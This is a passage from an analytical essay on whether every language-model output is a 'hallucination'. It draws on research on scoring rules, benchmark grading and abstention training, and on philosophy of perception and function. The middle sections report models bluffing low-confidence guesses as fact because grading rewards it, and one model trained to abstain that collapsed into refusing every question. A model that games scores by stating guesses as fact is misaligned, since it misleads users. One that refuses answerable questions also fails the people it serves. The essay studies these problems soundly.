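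He acknowledges that his scheme leaves some cases unsolved. For example, it is unclear whether "it's a warm day" follows from an input temperature above 22 °C. A checker who reads too literally might also reject "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a report on a sunny day because the data don't mention walls. He and his colleagues had similar trouble when they asked experts to assess advertisements. Some added details were very likely true given the input but didn't strictly follow from it. Others, such as a restaurant's "amazing atmosphere", had no basis in the input, but the researchers encouraged the experts to ignore them because nobody could easily prove them false in court, which is a different test from whether the output follows from the input.

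One response to vagueness is to replace yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, had five annotators decide whether each output followed from its reference, and treated the share who said no as the probability that the output was a hallucination. This records disagreement but doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed about the output, the reference or the meaning of "follows".

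Van Deemter's most serious objection concerns open-ended questions to chatbots. When someone asks for an essay, it is unclear which input the essay should express. One could treat all the training data as the input, but those data contain contradictions, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Every sentence would then follow from the training data, and no output could be a hallucination. Van Deemter mentions that a non-classical logic could block this result but would complicate the idea of "following from". Bang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that some part of the data support the output, but then a model can produce a claim in one answer and its opposite in another without either counting as a hallucination.

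The alternative is to ask whether the output is true, but van Deemter thinks it optimistic to expect an objective answer for a text such as a political essay. Even true sentences can mislead. If a weather forecast leaves out a hurricane, people will conclude that none is coming. The unified rule applies only to the claims an output makes, so that forecast passes unless an evaluator also counts what people will infer from it.

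None of this supports the all-hallucination thesis. Van Deemter holds that the task matters "hugely" for classifying errors and that the system's architecture doesn't. He complains that researchers have been careless about the relation between output and reference, and he proposes to fix this with more logic. That looks feasible for translation or summarization. For an essay with no source, people who use a relational definition have to choose a reference, and reasonable people will choose differently.

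### Whether the label explains anything

Another objection is that a relational label is applied after the fact and explains nothing. Scott Logic, a software company, argues this on its blog. When a picture falls off its hook, an investigator could find what went wrong, such as a bent nail, but dice occasionally roll six sixes in a row and there is no fault to find. Scott Logic thinks false output is like the dice rolls. It argues that a trivial change of wording or a second run often makes the error disappear, so the cases where a model hallucinates and those where it doesn't are "causally indistinguishable". It concludes that searching for causes is futile.

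Calling an output a hallucination under a relational definition doesn't imply that the model behaved abnormally, just as calling a train late doesn't imply that its engine is faulty. The part of the blog's argument that depends on this implication therefore doesn't apply to the relational definition. Whether a false sentence could count as a malfunction is a separate question. The word "late" also doesn't explain any delay, but a railway needs it to count delays, notice when most of them happen on one line, and check the signals there.

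Maynez and colleagues studied models trained to summarize articles, with each article's opening sentence serving as the example summary. Journalists often included true information in that sentence that the rest of the article lacks, and Maynez and colleagues name this mismatch as one thing that makes such models prone to hallucinate. Cao and colleagues later changed the training to penalize names and numbers that their classifier marked as non-factual. The resulting summaries were more factual and still used about as much new wording.

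Their classifier also counts against the word "indistinguishable". It classified each name or number as factual or non-factual using the probability one language model gave it without the article, the probability another gave it with the article, and whether it appeared in the article. It was correct 91% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only looked for matching words. The blog is right that nothing explains why, in a single draw, the program produced September 10 for the clerk and not September 11. But the birthday result by Kalai and colleagues helps explain why models get obscure people's birthdays wrong far more often than Einstein's.

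Most people who define hallucination as a mismatch treat its causes as a separate question. Bang and colleagues list missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and errors from the model's design and training. They also point out that the remedies differ. Declining to answer avoids a hallucination but doesn't add to the model's knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply missing facts. Simhi and colleagues found that mitigation improves when hallucinations caused by missing knowledge are separated from those that occur even though the model has the knowledge. They also found that different models hallucinate on different questions, so a detector works better with examples from the model it monitors.

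The charge does hold against tests that record only whether an answer was correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that such tests give the same mark to a model that was wrong with high confidence and one that was wrong but expressed suitable doubt. It proposes judging whether a response was appropriate given whether the model had access to the information. "She was born on September 10" and "I'm not sure, but possibly September 10" contain the same wrong date, but only the first is likely to be repeated as fact in a biography of the clerk. A relational definition can account for this difference by comparing the answer with the model's own uncertainty. Whether the answer counts as a hallucination then depends on the model's state when it answered. Some researchers go further and define hallucination as guessing.

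## Hallucination as guessing when the model is unsure

The guessing view falls between the other two positions. Its supporters accept that a language model predicts every token it writes, whether the result is true or false. They object only when the model states a poorly supported prediction as fact. The same loop produced "Paris" and "September 10", but supporters distinguish between them because the first had a probability of 0.96 and the second had 0.004.

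Few of them turn it into a definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* comes close by describing "confabulation", a form of hallucination in which a model answers without enough knowledge to support the answer, so its replies vary arbitrarily from one run to the next. Kalai and colleagues, who made the guessing view prominent in 2025, instead define hallucination by whether the output is false. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, record his definition as "false information that a language model outputs". Kalai uses guessing to explain much of that false information. The two definitions differ when a guess happens to be correct. If the clerk really was born on September 10, the model guessed but didn't hallucinate by Kalai's definition.

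### The exam analogy

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (March 2026) that hallucinations are guesses. At school he filled in bubble C whenever he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, and he thinks this probably earned him a couple of points. The same reasoning would have justified writing "John Smith" for every name he didn't know. By his figures, about one American in 10,000 has that name, so this might have earned him one more point in his whole school career. He also imagines a student essay that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the cotton gin in 1910 and cites a historian named John Smith. A one-in-a-million chance of being right is better than none, but embarrassment stops nearly every student from handing in an essay like that. He writes that AI systems have no shame and that training makes them guess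 trillions of times.

For Alexander, then, the interesting question is why a model ever doesn't hallucinate. He answers that it starts out "hallucinating 100% of the time" and that companies reduce the rate during post-training until they consider it acceptable. Taken literally, the first claim is that every output of a base model is a hallucination, even "Paris". But his examples are all questions that the student can't answer, so he may mean only that a model never leaves a blank before post-training. Either way, the second claim contradicts the thesis that all output is hallucination, because under that thesis the rate would still be 100% after post-training.

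Alexander and tante also disagree about the word "hallucination". tante applies it to all output to warn people that the machine has no contact with the world. Alexander dislikes it because it makes the errors sound alien, when students guess in exams too. He had planned to call his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because researchers had found features related to deception active in models as they hallucinated, but friends talked him out of it. Lying would mean withholding a better answer than "John Smith", and the model doesn't have one.

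He is imprecise when he says that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. Pretraining does punish wrong guesses, because it scores the whole probability distribution. The penalty for each prediction is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a birthday is equally likely to fall on any of 365 days. A model that spreads its probability evenly gets a penalty of log(365), or about 5.9, whatever the date turns out to be. A model that assigns 0.99 to one date and spreads the rest over the others gets a penalty of about 10.5 on average. Pretraining therefore favors probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty. The answer becomes a bluff when the program draws one date and prints it as a plain statement. The exam analogy fits the later stages of training better, when a grader marks the finished answer.

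### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, so answering never has a lower expected score than abstaining. If the question asks for a day of the year, even a random guess has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers.

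They propose to charge for errors and to announce the price. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose the model is 60% confident in an answer and the threshold is 0.75. A mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. If the threshold is 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point, the expected score for answering is 0.2, and the model should answer.

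| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | "Paris" (p = 0.96) | An answer with p = 0.6 | The clerk's birthday (p = 0.004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.84 | −0.60 | −2.98 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 | −3.00 | −8.96 |

(The 2025 text prints the cost at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The Indian entrance exams JEE and NEET use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rule before they start. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question with its scoring rule attached an "open rubric". They think the rule has to be visible because no single threshold suits every use. For example, an invented weight limit for an elevator does more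 damage than an invented expansion of an acronym.

People who treat unsupported guesses as hallucinations have to say how much support is enough, just as people who use a relational definition have to choose a reference. The threshold depends on the setting, since 60% confidence is enough for an answer in a pub quiz but not for a sign in an elevator.

### What the benchmarks pay for

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards mostly as they stood in June 2025, score abstention. Nine of the ten mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes its tests or doesn't. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 to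 a reply that doesn't help with the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so a wrong guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers note that one of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests do accept "I don't know". Still, these are the scores that developers advertise. Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialized hallucination test would change much. A single test can stop a chatbot from opening every reply with "Certainly", because no other score depends on that word. But a model that learns to abstain gets lower scores on nearly all of these benchmarks.

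The effect was large in two OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without any scoring rule and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule given | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule given | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
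| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a 1-point penalty per error, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from leaving questions unanswered.

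The table also supports the claim that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When told to guess instead of abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right, so roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong.

### Telling the model the stakes

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucination. In this fix, the model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first one, and if they don't, the model abstains. The researchers ran it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

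Without a stated rule, the fix reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a company that watches accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the fix raised every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 per question and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. When errors carried no penalty, abstaining would have broken the instruction to guess, so the test used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

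The four models without the fix abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, as the proposal intends, but not nearly often enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, they all scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Stating the penalty evidently doesn't enable a model to judge when to risk an answer. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well under open rubrics and still guess when unsure in everyday use.

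### Training a model to abstain

Training can use the same scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's sampled answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models this way on medical multiple-choice questions, with rewards for "I don't know" that ranged from −0.5 to 0.3. With the reward at 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It also gave fewer correct answers, and about one in six of its remaining answers was wrong.

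The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on every question. A model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. It can also be hard to correct with further training, because all its sampled answers get the same reward and the program has no better answer to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse and proposes a fix. On open-ended questions, by contrast, the training failed because the models said "I don't know" so rarely to begin with that the program had hardly any abstentions to reward.

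*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for their answers, and it makes the reward for refusing depend on the question. The training program estimates the agent's chance *p* of answering correctly and sets the reward for a refusal at 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the average reward is 0.8 for an attempt and only 0.2 for a refusal. If *p* is 0.3, the reward for refusing is 0.7, so refusing is the better choice. To stop the agent from refusing everything, the training adds a penalty based partly on the number of refusals expected from the estimates across a whole batch of questions.

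Training with one fixed penalty for errors gives a model a single confidence threshold for answering. TruthRL, for example, subtracts 1 point for each error, which teaches a model to answer when it is more than 50% confident. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, so a hospital and a quiz app would need different models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading. It reports competitive calibration and little loss of general ability.

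Training of this kind needs some measure of confidence, and convenient measures can mislead. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from supplied documents or say "I don't know", uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This takes little compute because it requires no repeated sampling. But suppose the model writes "Orla Venstrand was born on September 10" in eight tokens, with probabilities near 1 for all but the month and the day, which have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.04. The average is about 0.77, even though the probability of the date is only 1 in 250. The measure is safer when the answer is only the date.

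### Falsehoods that aren't guesses

Penalties for errors deter a model only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it has absorbed a popular misconception and gives it a probability of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Answering therefore has an expected score of 0.6 by the model's own probabilities, so the model answers and loses 3 points. Nothing in its distribution marks that answer as a guess. Kalai and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they list errors copied from the training data and letter counting among the causes of false output. They also discuss invented references to books and articles. A shortage of data is a poor explanation for these, since most publications are mentioned in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

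The two-answer experiment gives a rough estimate of how many errors are guesses, meaning errors that vary from run to run. Subtracting the published scores shows that the consistency check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 30% to 20%. In three of the four models, about two-thirds of the errors disappeared when the two answers had to agree, compared with one-third in Claude Opus 4.5. Two samples are a crude test, since a model can make the same wrong guess twice by chance, but too many errors remain for guessing to explain them all.

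Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, accept that abstention suppresses false statements, but reply that it does not fill the gap in the model's knowledge. They would not call Alexander's standard case a hallucination, because they class a bluff as a reward error.

Kalai and colleagues reply that search can supply many missing facts, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Some birthdays appear in no source a model could read, so "I don't know" is the best answer any system can give about them.

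## Whether one process means one kind of output

A stopped clock and a working thermometer both satisfy the first two premises of the argument for the all-hallucination thesis, because each produces its true and false readings by one process and neither checks them against anything. The clock's hands don't move, so it is right twice a day, but only by luck. The thermometer reads too high when the sun shines on it, but it is right most of the time, and not by luck, because its liquid expands and contracts with heat.

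The stopped clock shows the right time at ten past four, but it would have shown 4:10 at six o'clock as well. The thermometer would have read about five degrees lower if the air had been five degrees colder. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the fact had been different, the output would have differed to match. Even the thermometer's false readings have some of it, since a thermometer in the sun would still read lower on a colder day.

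Philosophers who study knowledge use such conditions to exclude luck. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) describes them as ruling out true beliefs that would be false in very similar cases. Anyone who looks at the stopped clock at ten past four has such a belief, because if she had looked five minutes later, she would have been wrong by five minutes.

A few papers have applied the idea of luck to language models. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts philosophers' definitions of knowledge to models, including one that excludes lucky guesses because nothing justifies them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between an accurate performance, which hits the target, and an apt one, which hits it through skill. When a model takes the right action but explains it wrongly, the paper treats the success as luck.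 That inference is doubtful, since a skilled cyclist can have a mistaken theory of how she stays upright. Even if the inference holds, the paper claims only that outputs can be accurate without being apt, which doesn't show that every output is a hallucination.

### How finely to divide a process

The word "process" also raises a problem. In 1979 Alvin Goldman defended reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. He listed perception, memory and good reasoning among the reliable processes, and wishful thinking and guesswork among the unreliable ones. The theory needs a way to decide which process produced a given belief. This is called the generality problem, and PhilArchive traces its earliest statement to Goldman.

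Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith sees a maple through her window and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to endlessly many types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. Sight is fairly reliable in general, and judging a maple by its leaves is more reliable, but people are bad at classifying trees behind solid obstructions.

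The two sentences about France and the clerk raise the same difficulty, though nobody appears to have published the argument in that form. The model predicts the next token in both cases, but it is also recalling a capital named thousands of times in the training text when it prints "Paris", and inventing a birthday when it prints "September 10". Suppose users ask 900 questions about capitals, which the model gets right 96% of the time, and 100 about the birthdays of obscure people, which it gets right once in 365. Next-token prediction then has a success rate of about 86%. If users instead ask 100 questions about capitals and 900 about birthdays, the rate falls to about 10%, although the model produces "Paris" in the same way as before. The success rate of next-token prediction therefore depends mostly on what people ask, while the rates for recalling capitals and inventing birthdays stay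 at 96% and about 0.3%.

A defender of the thesis can reply that "inventing" already contains a judgment, because people use the word only after finding that the date is wrong. Conee and Feldman would take this objection seriously, since they require a solution to follow a general principle, classify beliefs sensibly, and keep evaluation out of the description of the process. But a narrow description needn't mention truth. "Stating a birth date for someone whose birth date the training text omits" fits the clerk's case whether or not the date is right, and anyone with access to the training text could apply it before checking the answer. The result by Kalai and colleagues on birthdays that appear only once similarly predicts errors from the data. They add that their analysis doesn't rely on any property of next-word prediction. If other kinds of generator would make the same errors, "predicting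 the next token" is a poor explanation of them.

Narrow descriptions can also conflict with each other. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* sorts output by whether evidence in the current context supports it, so it groups "Paris" with "September 10" if the model gives both answers without a document. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a principled choice of description "worse than bleak", and PhilArchive's overview treats the question as unsettled. This is as much a problem for anyone who argues from "one process" as it is for reliabilists, because that argument assumes that the broad description is the right one.

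Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, raises the generality problem for systems built on language models. If people describe a model with a search tool as a system that answers medical questions reliably, they may trust it with questions that no search can answer, such as what a patient's blood pressure is now. Reynolds would describe the system in advance by its training history, its tools and its ways of correcting errors, and keep the description only if it predicts performance on new tasks or helps people choose improvements. He proposes a test in which search should mainly help with questions that clinical guidelines answer, while a measuring tool should mainly help with questions about a particular patient. If search helped equally with both, his division would be wrong. So far he has tested the analysis only on simulated data, and he concedes that a simpler theory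 about what information the system has could predict the same pattern. Still, his standard is sensible, and "predicting the next token" does poorly on it because that description gives no reason to trust the model more about capitals than about birthdays.

### Seeing and hallucinating

Philosophers of perception have argued for decades over a similar inference. Someone who sees a red apple and someone who hallucinates one may each be unable to tell, from the experience alone, which they are doing. Many philosophers infer that both have the same kind of experience, called a common factor, and differ only in whether an apple is there and causes the experience in the right way.

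Disjunctivists reject this inference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) explains. J. M. Hinton argued in 1967 that "I seem to see a flash of light" may mean only that either I see a flash or I'm having the illusion of one, without reporting any experience common to both cases. The theory takes its name from this "either … or". Hinton also pointed out that two experiences may merely seem to have something in common. Paul Snowdon, M. G. F. Martin and others developed the view. Martin holds that when someone sees a tree, the tree itself is part of the experience, so a hallucination, which has no tree in it, must be a fundamentally different kind of event.

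Disjunctivists then have to explain why seeing and hallucinating can seem the same. Some say that all there is to a hallucination is that the person can't tell it from seeing. *The Epistemic Conception of Hallucination* objects that this account has trouble with unsophisticated creatures, which may hallucinate even though they can't reflect on what they can tell apart.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply this dispute to language models, and it only partly fits them. Hinton's point applies to someone who reads two equally fluent sentences and infers that the model must have produced them in the same way. It is a weaker objection to Karpathy, who knows how the program works and doesn't have to infer a shared process from how its sentences look. Martin's theory doesn't apply well, because France isn't part of the model's computation in the way that he thinks the tree is part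 of the experience of seeing it.

But the common-factor theory doesn't help the all-hallucination thesis either. Its supporters believe that seeing and hallucinating involve the same kind of experience, and they can still use the two words to mark a useful distinction. (Some researchers do call ordinary perception a form of hallucination, but their reasons come from the psychology of perception.)

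### Lewis's test

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asked what seeing requires besides an experience that is caused by the scene and matches it. In one example, a blind man has a light meter on his head, connected to electrodes in his brain. Whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, the electrodes make him experience the same landscape. By chance, he is facing a landscape just like it. The scene causes the experience and the two match, but he would have had the same experience in front of a brightly lit car park. Lewis calls this a veridical, or true, hallucination and the match "a lucky accident".

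Lewis holds that a person sees only if their experience would have varied with the scene. There must be a large range of alternative scenes that would each have caused a closely matching experience, with many different experiences among them. The mechanism doesn't matter, so someone with a television camera connected to their brain could see. Nor does the success rate. If the camera has a loose wire that seldom makes contact, the wearer sees whenever it does, but a long run of lucky matches would still be hallucination. The traveller in the KMWorld column, who constantly hallucinates oases, is therefore hallucinating even when there is an oasis in front of him.

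No published work appears to apply Lewis's test to language models, so applying it to the capital and the birthday is new, and critics haven't examined it. Because the program samples, the test has to concern probabilities. If the French government had sat in Lyon for the past few centuries, newspapers and atlases would have named Lyon as the capital, and training on them would have made "Lyon" the likely token. This can't be tested directly, but a model that also gives Tokyo for Japan and Nairobi for Kenya shows that its answers vary with the facts. The minutes that mention the clerk, by contrast, would read the same whether she was born in June or in September, so training on them would have produced the same spread of probabilities over the calendar. If the program prints "September 10" and that is her birthday, the sentence is a veridical hallucination.

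| | Probabilities depend on the fact | Probabilities don't depend on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| True output | "The capital of France is Paris" | "Orla Venstrand was born on September 10", if she was |
| False output | "The capital of France is Lyon", a rare draw | "Orla Venstrand was born on September 10", if she was born on 2 June |

The clerk even helps to cause the sentence about her, since the minutes wouldn't mention her if she didn't exist. But she only triggers the sentence, just as the landscape triggers the blind man's experience without affecting its content.

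A simpler check for luck is to rephrase the question. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that one correct answer isn't enough to establish what a model knows. It measures knowledge by whether the model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, however the question is phrased. This would expose most guesses, but it varies only the question, not the fact. A clock stopped at ten past four would pass such a check at that time, because it gives everyone who looks at it the same correct answer.

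Checking an answer against a record can also mislead. Lewis imagines a computer that predicts a man's random hallucinations and lights up a screen in front of him to match them. His experience always fits the screen, but only because both come from earlier states of his brain. Similarly, if the harbour office had used the same model to fill a gap in its staff list, the list and the model might both give September 10. The model's answer would match the list, though neither the answer nor the list entry would depend on the clerk's birthday.

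Lewis expected borderline cases, because the range of alternatives can be wide or narrow and the match close or loose. If the minutes record that the councillors congratulated the clerk on her birthday at their September meeting, the month in the model's answer depends on the facts and the day is a guess.

Lewis's hardest case involves a man with normal eyes and a censor who would force the same experience on him whatever the scene. The censor never acts, because the scene happens to match that experience. Lewis denies that the man sees, because he cannot tell one scene from another. By the same reasoning, a filter that would replace any other answer with "Paris" makes the answer independent of the facts, even if it never replaces one. Many people would rather say that the model recalled the capital and the filter did nothing. *Censored Vision*, a later discussion of the example, describes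 it as a case of outside interference with a mechanism, and one could hold that the mechanism matters more than what the interference would have done.

A model's output can also stop depending on a fact when training ends. After the harbour clerk retires, a model without search will keep giving her old job. Reynolds, in the closest published treatment of this problem, calls an output answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the whole system (the model with its tools, records and reviewers) produces, accepts or withdraws. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and later checks, and weakly answerable if a model writes it because such numbers suit a lab report. Answerability is derivative when it comes from corrections people made to the text before training, and live when a new mismatch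 can still affect what the system does.

Reynolds also warns that learning from human text isn't enough for derivative answerability. A model trained on propaganda may absorb what pleased a party or persuaded an audience, in which case its output depends on text that didn't depend on the facts.

### What the thesis would still need

Even if one process produces all of a language model's output, a further premise is needed to conclude that all of it is hallucination. One such premise is that no output depends on the fact it states. This is plausible for facts that the training text never recorded, and for facts that have changed since training if the model can't search, but it is false when a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France.

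Critics have offered other premises that would cover all output. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* again cites the lack of a check on truth, but the thermometer has no such check either. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) claims that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth can't constrain what they generate in the way factual discourse requires. Experiments on models' internal activity bear on that claim, but even if it is correct, a thermometer doesn't represent propositions either, and the temperature still constrains its reading.

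tante's argument from the missing stimulus gets some support from Lewis. In one of his examples, visual memory makes a man seem to see a scene from long ago. The experience matches the past scene, which helped to cause it, but Lewis classes it as a hallucination because the scene isn't before the man's eyes. A model without a camera never has a scene before it, so tante could say that all its output is like this. But the man is hallucinating because he seems to see something that isn't there. If he closed his eyes and remembered the same scene, nobody would call it a hallucination, and a question about the capital of France is much more like a request to remember.

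A defender could instead insist that the broad process determines the word, whatever the output depends on. But that gives no reason to choose "hallucination" over "knowledge". *Defining Knowledge* mentions an extreme definition on which a language model knows whatever it outputs. Someone could extend "knowledge" from true answers to false ones because the same process produced both, just as the defender extends "hallucination" from false answers to true ones.

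Naming outputs by how the model produced them, as the fourth premise requires, can equally lead to a narrower usage, in which "hallucination" covers only outputs that don't depend on the facts. "September 10" would be a hallucination even if it were correct, and an occasional "Lyon" would be an ordinary mistake. Some published definitions come close to part of this usage. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, reports one that, like the definition used for summaries, covers unsupported responses even if parts of them happen to be true. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), like Bang and colleagues, doesn't count errors copied from the training data as hallucinations. The narrower usage would be harder to apply than a check for truth, because finding out whether a correct sentence was lucky would require examining the training data or the network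 itself.

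## Whether a text generator not built for truth can malfunction

A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is for, so a false answer from a language model can be a malfunction only if giving true answers is part of what the model is for. People who call a false answer a glitch assume that it is. Anyone who thinks that a language model only continues text will say that it worked just as well when it invented a harbour clerk's birthday as when it named the capital of France.

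In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of machine mistakes. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault stops the machine from behaving as its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine prints something false, which is possible only if someone attaches a meaning to what it prints. A machine with no fault can still make an error of conclusion, for example by printing "0 = 1" repeatedly. Turing also expected that a machine that drew general conclusions from evidence would sometimes get them wrong, because no such method is infallible.

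If Orla Venstrand was born on June 2, the output "Orla Venstrand was born on September 10" is an error of conclusion rather than an error of functioning, because the processor did all its multiplications correctly.

But a machine can malfunction without a broken part. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table on the chip lacked a few entries. The chip used the same procedure for the divisions it got right and the ones it got wrong, and it ran exactly as its blueprint specified. Intel still offered replacements, because people had bought the processor to do arithmetic. So even if a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, that doesn't show that it can't malfunction.

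Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would question whether a language model can make even an error of conclusion. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or about sports equipment, and they argue that only the speaker's intention determines which one it is about. They think a language model has no such intentions, so its sentences have no literal meaning and can't be true or false. Yet they accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these sentences. Turing's definition requires only that someone attach a meaning to the output, and a biographer who copies "September 10" into a book has done that.

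### Functions by selection, design and use

Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function. Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, from the 1980s, bases function on history. A heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, which helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A heart that can't pump therefore still has that function but fails to perform it. A thing can also have a function it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm cells die without fertilizing an egg, even though that is their function. A model's error rate therefore can't show by itself whether producing true statements is one of its functions.

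A tool's function seems to depend more on what its designers and users intend than on its ancestry. In a 2010 book on technical functions, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, and they require good reasons to believe the plan will work. If a screwdriver snaps when someone uses it as a crowbar, the plan is at fault.

On any of these theories, a thing can fail without malfunctioning, as a fishing net in good condition does when it comes up empty. A net with a hole in it is defective even when it catches a fish. A wrong guess is therefore not necessarily a malfunction, since guessing may still have been the right thing to do.

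Software is a harder case because it doesn't wear out. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish dysfunction, in which an artefact doesn't do what it should, from misfunction, in which it may do its job but at least occasionally also has unwanted effects. They argue that software can misfunction in a limited sense but can't dysfunction, provided that "software" means the program and not a particular copy. One toaster can burn out while others of the same model still work. If a program gives a wrong result and the hardware is sound, every copy will give the same result, so the fault must be in the design.

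Every copy of the model that generated the clerk's false birthday likewise has the same parameters and assigns the same probability to each date, so no copy has broken down. Under this analysis, the false date is a failure of design, if it is a failure at all.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) challenge the claim that all software failures not caused by hardware are design errors. They argue that the claim rests on two presuppositions, one of which they call "complete control". Developers of language models don't have complete control. They choose the shape of the network, the training data and the rewards, but training sets the parameters, and nobody decided that "September" should be slightly more probable than "March" for this clerk. Fresco and Primiero, two of the three philosophers who wrote about malfunctioning software, had argued earlier in *Miscomputation*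 (2013) that malfunction in the usual sense is only one way a computation can go wrong.

### The bullshit thesis

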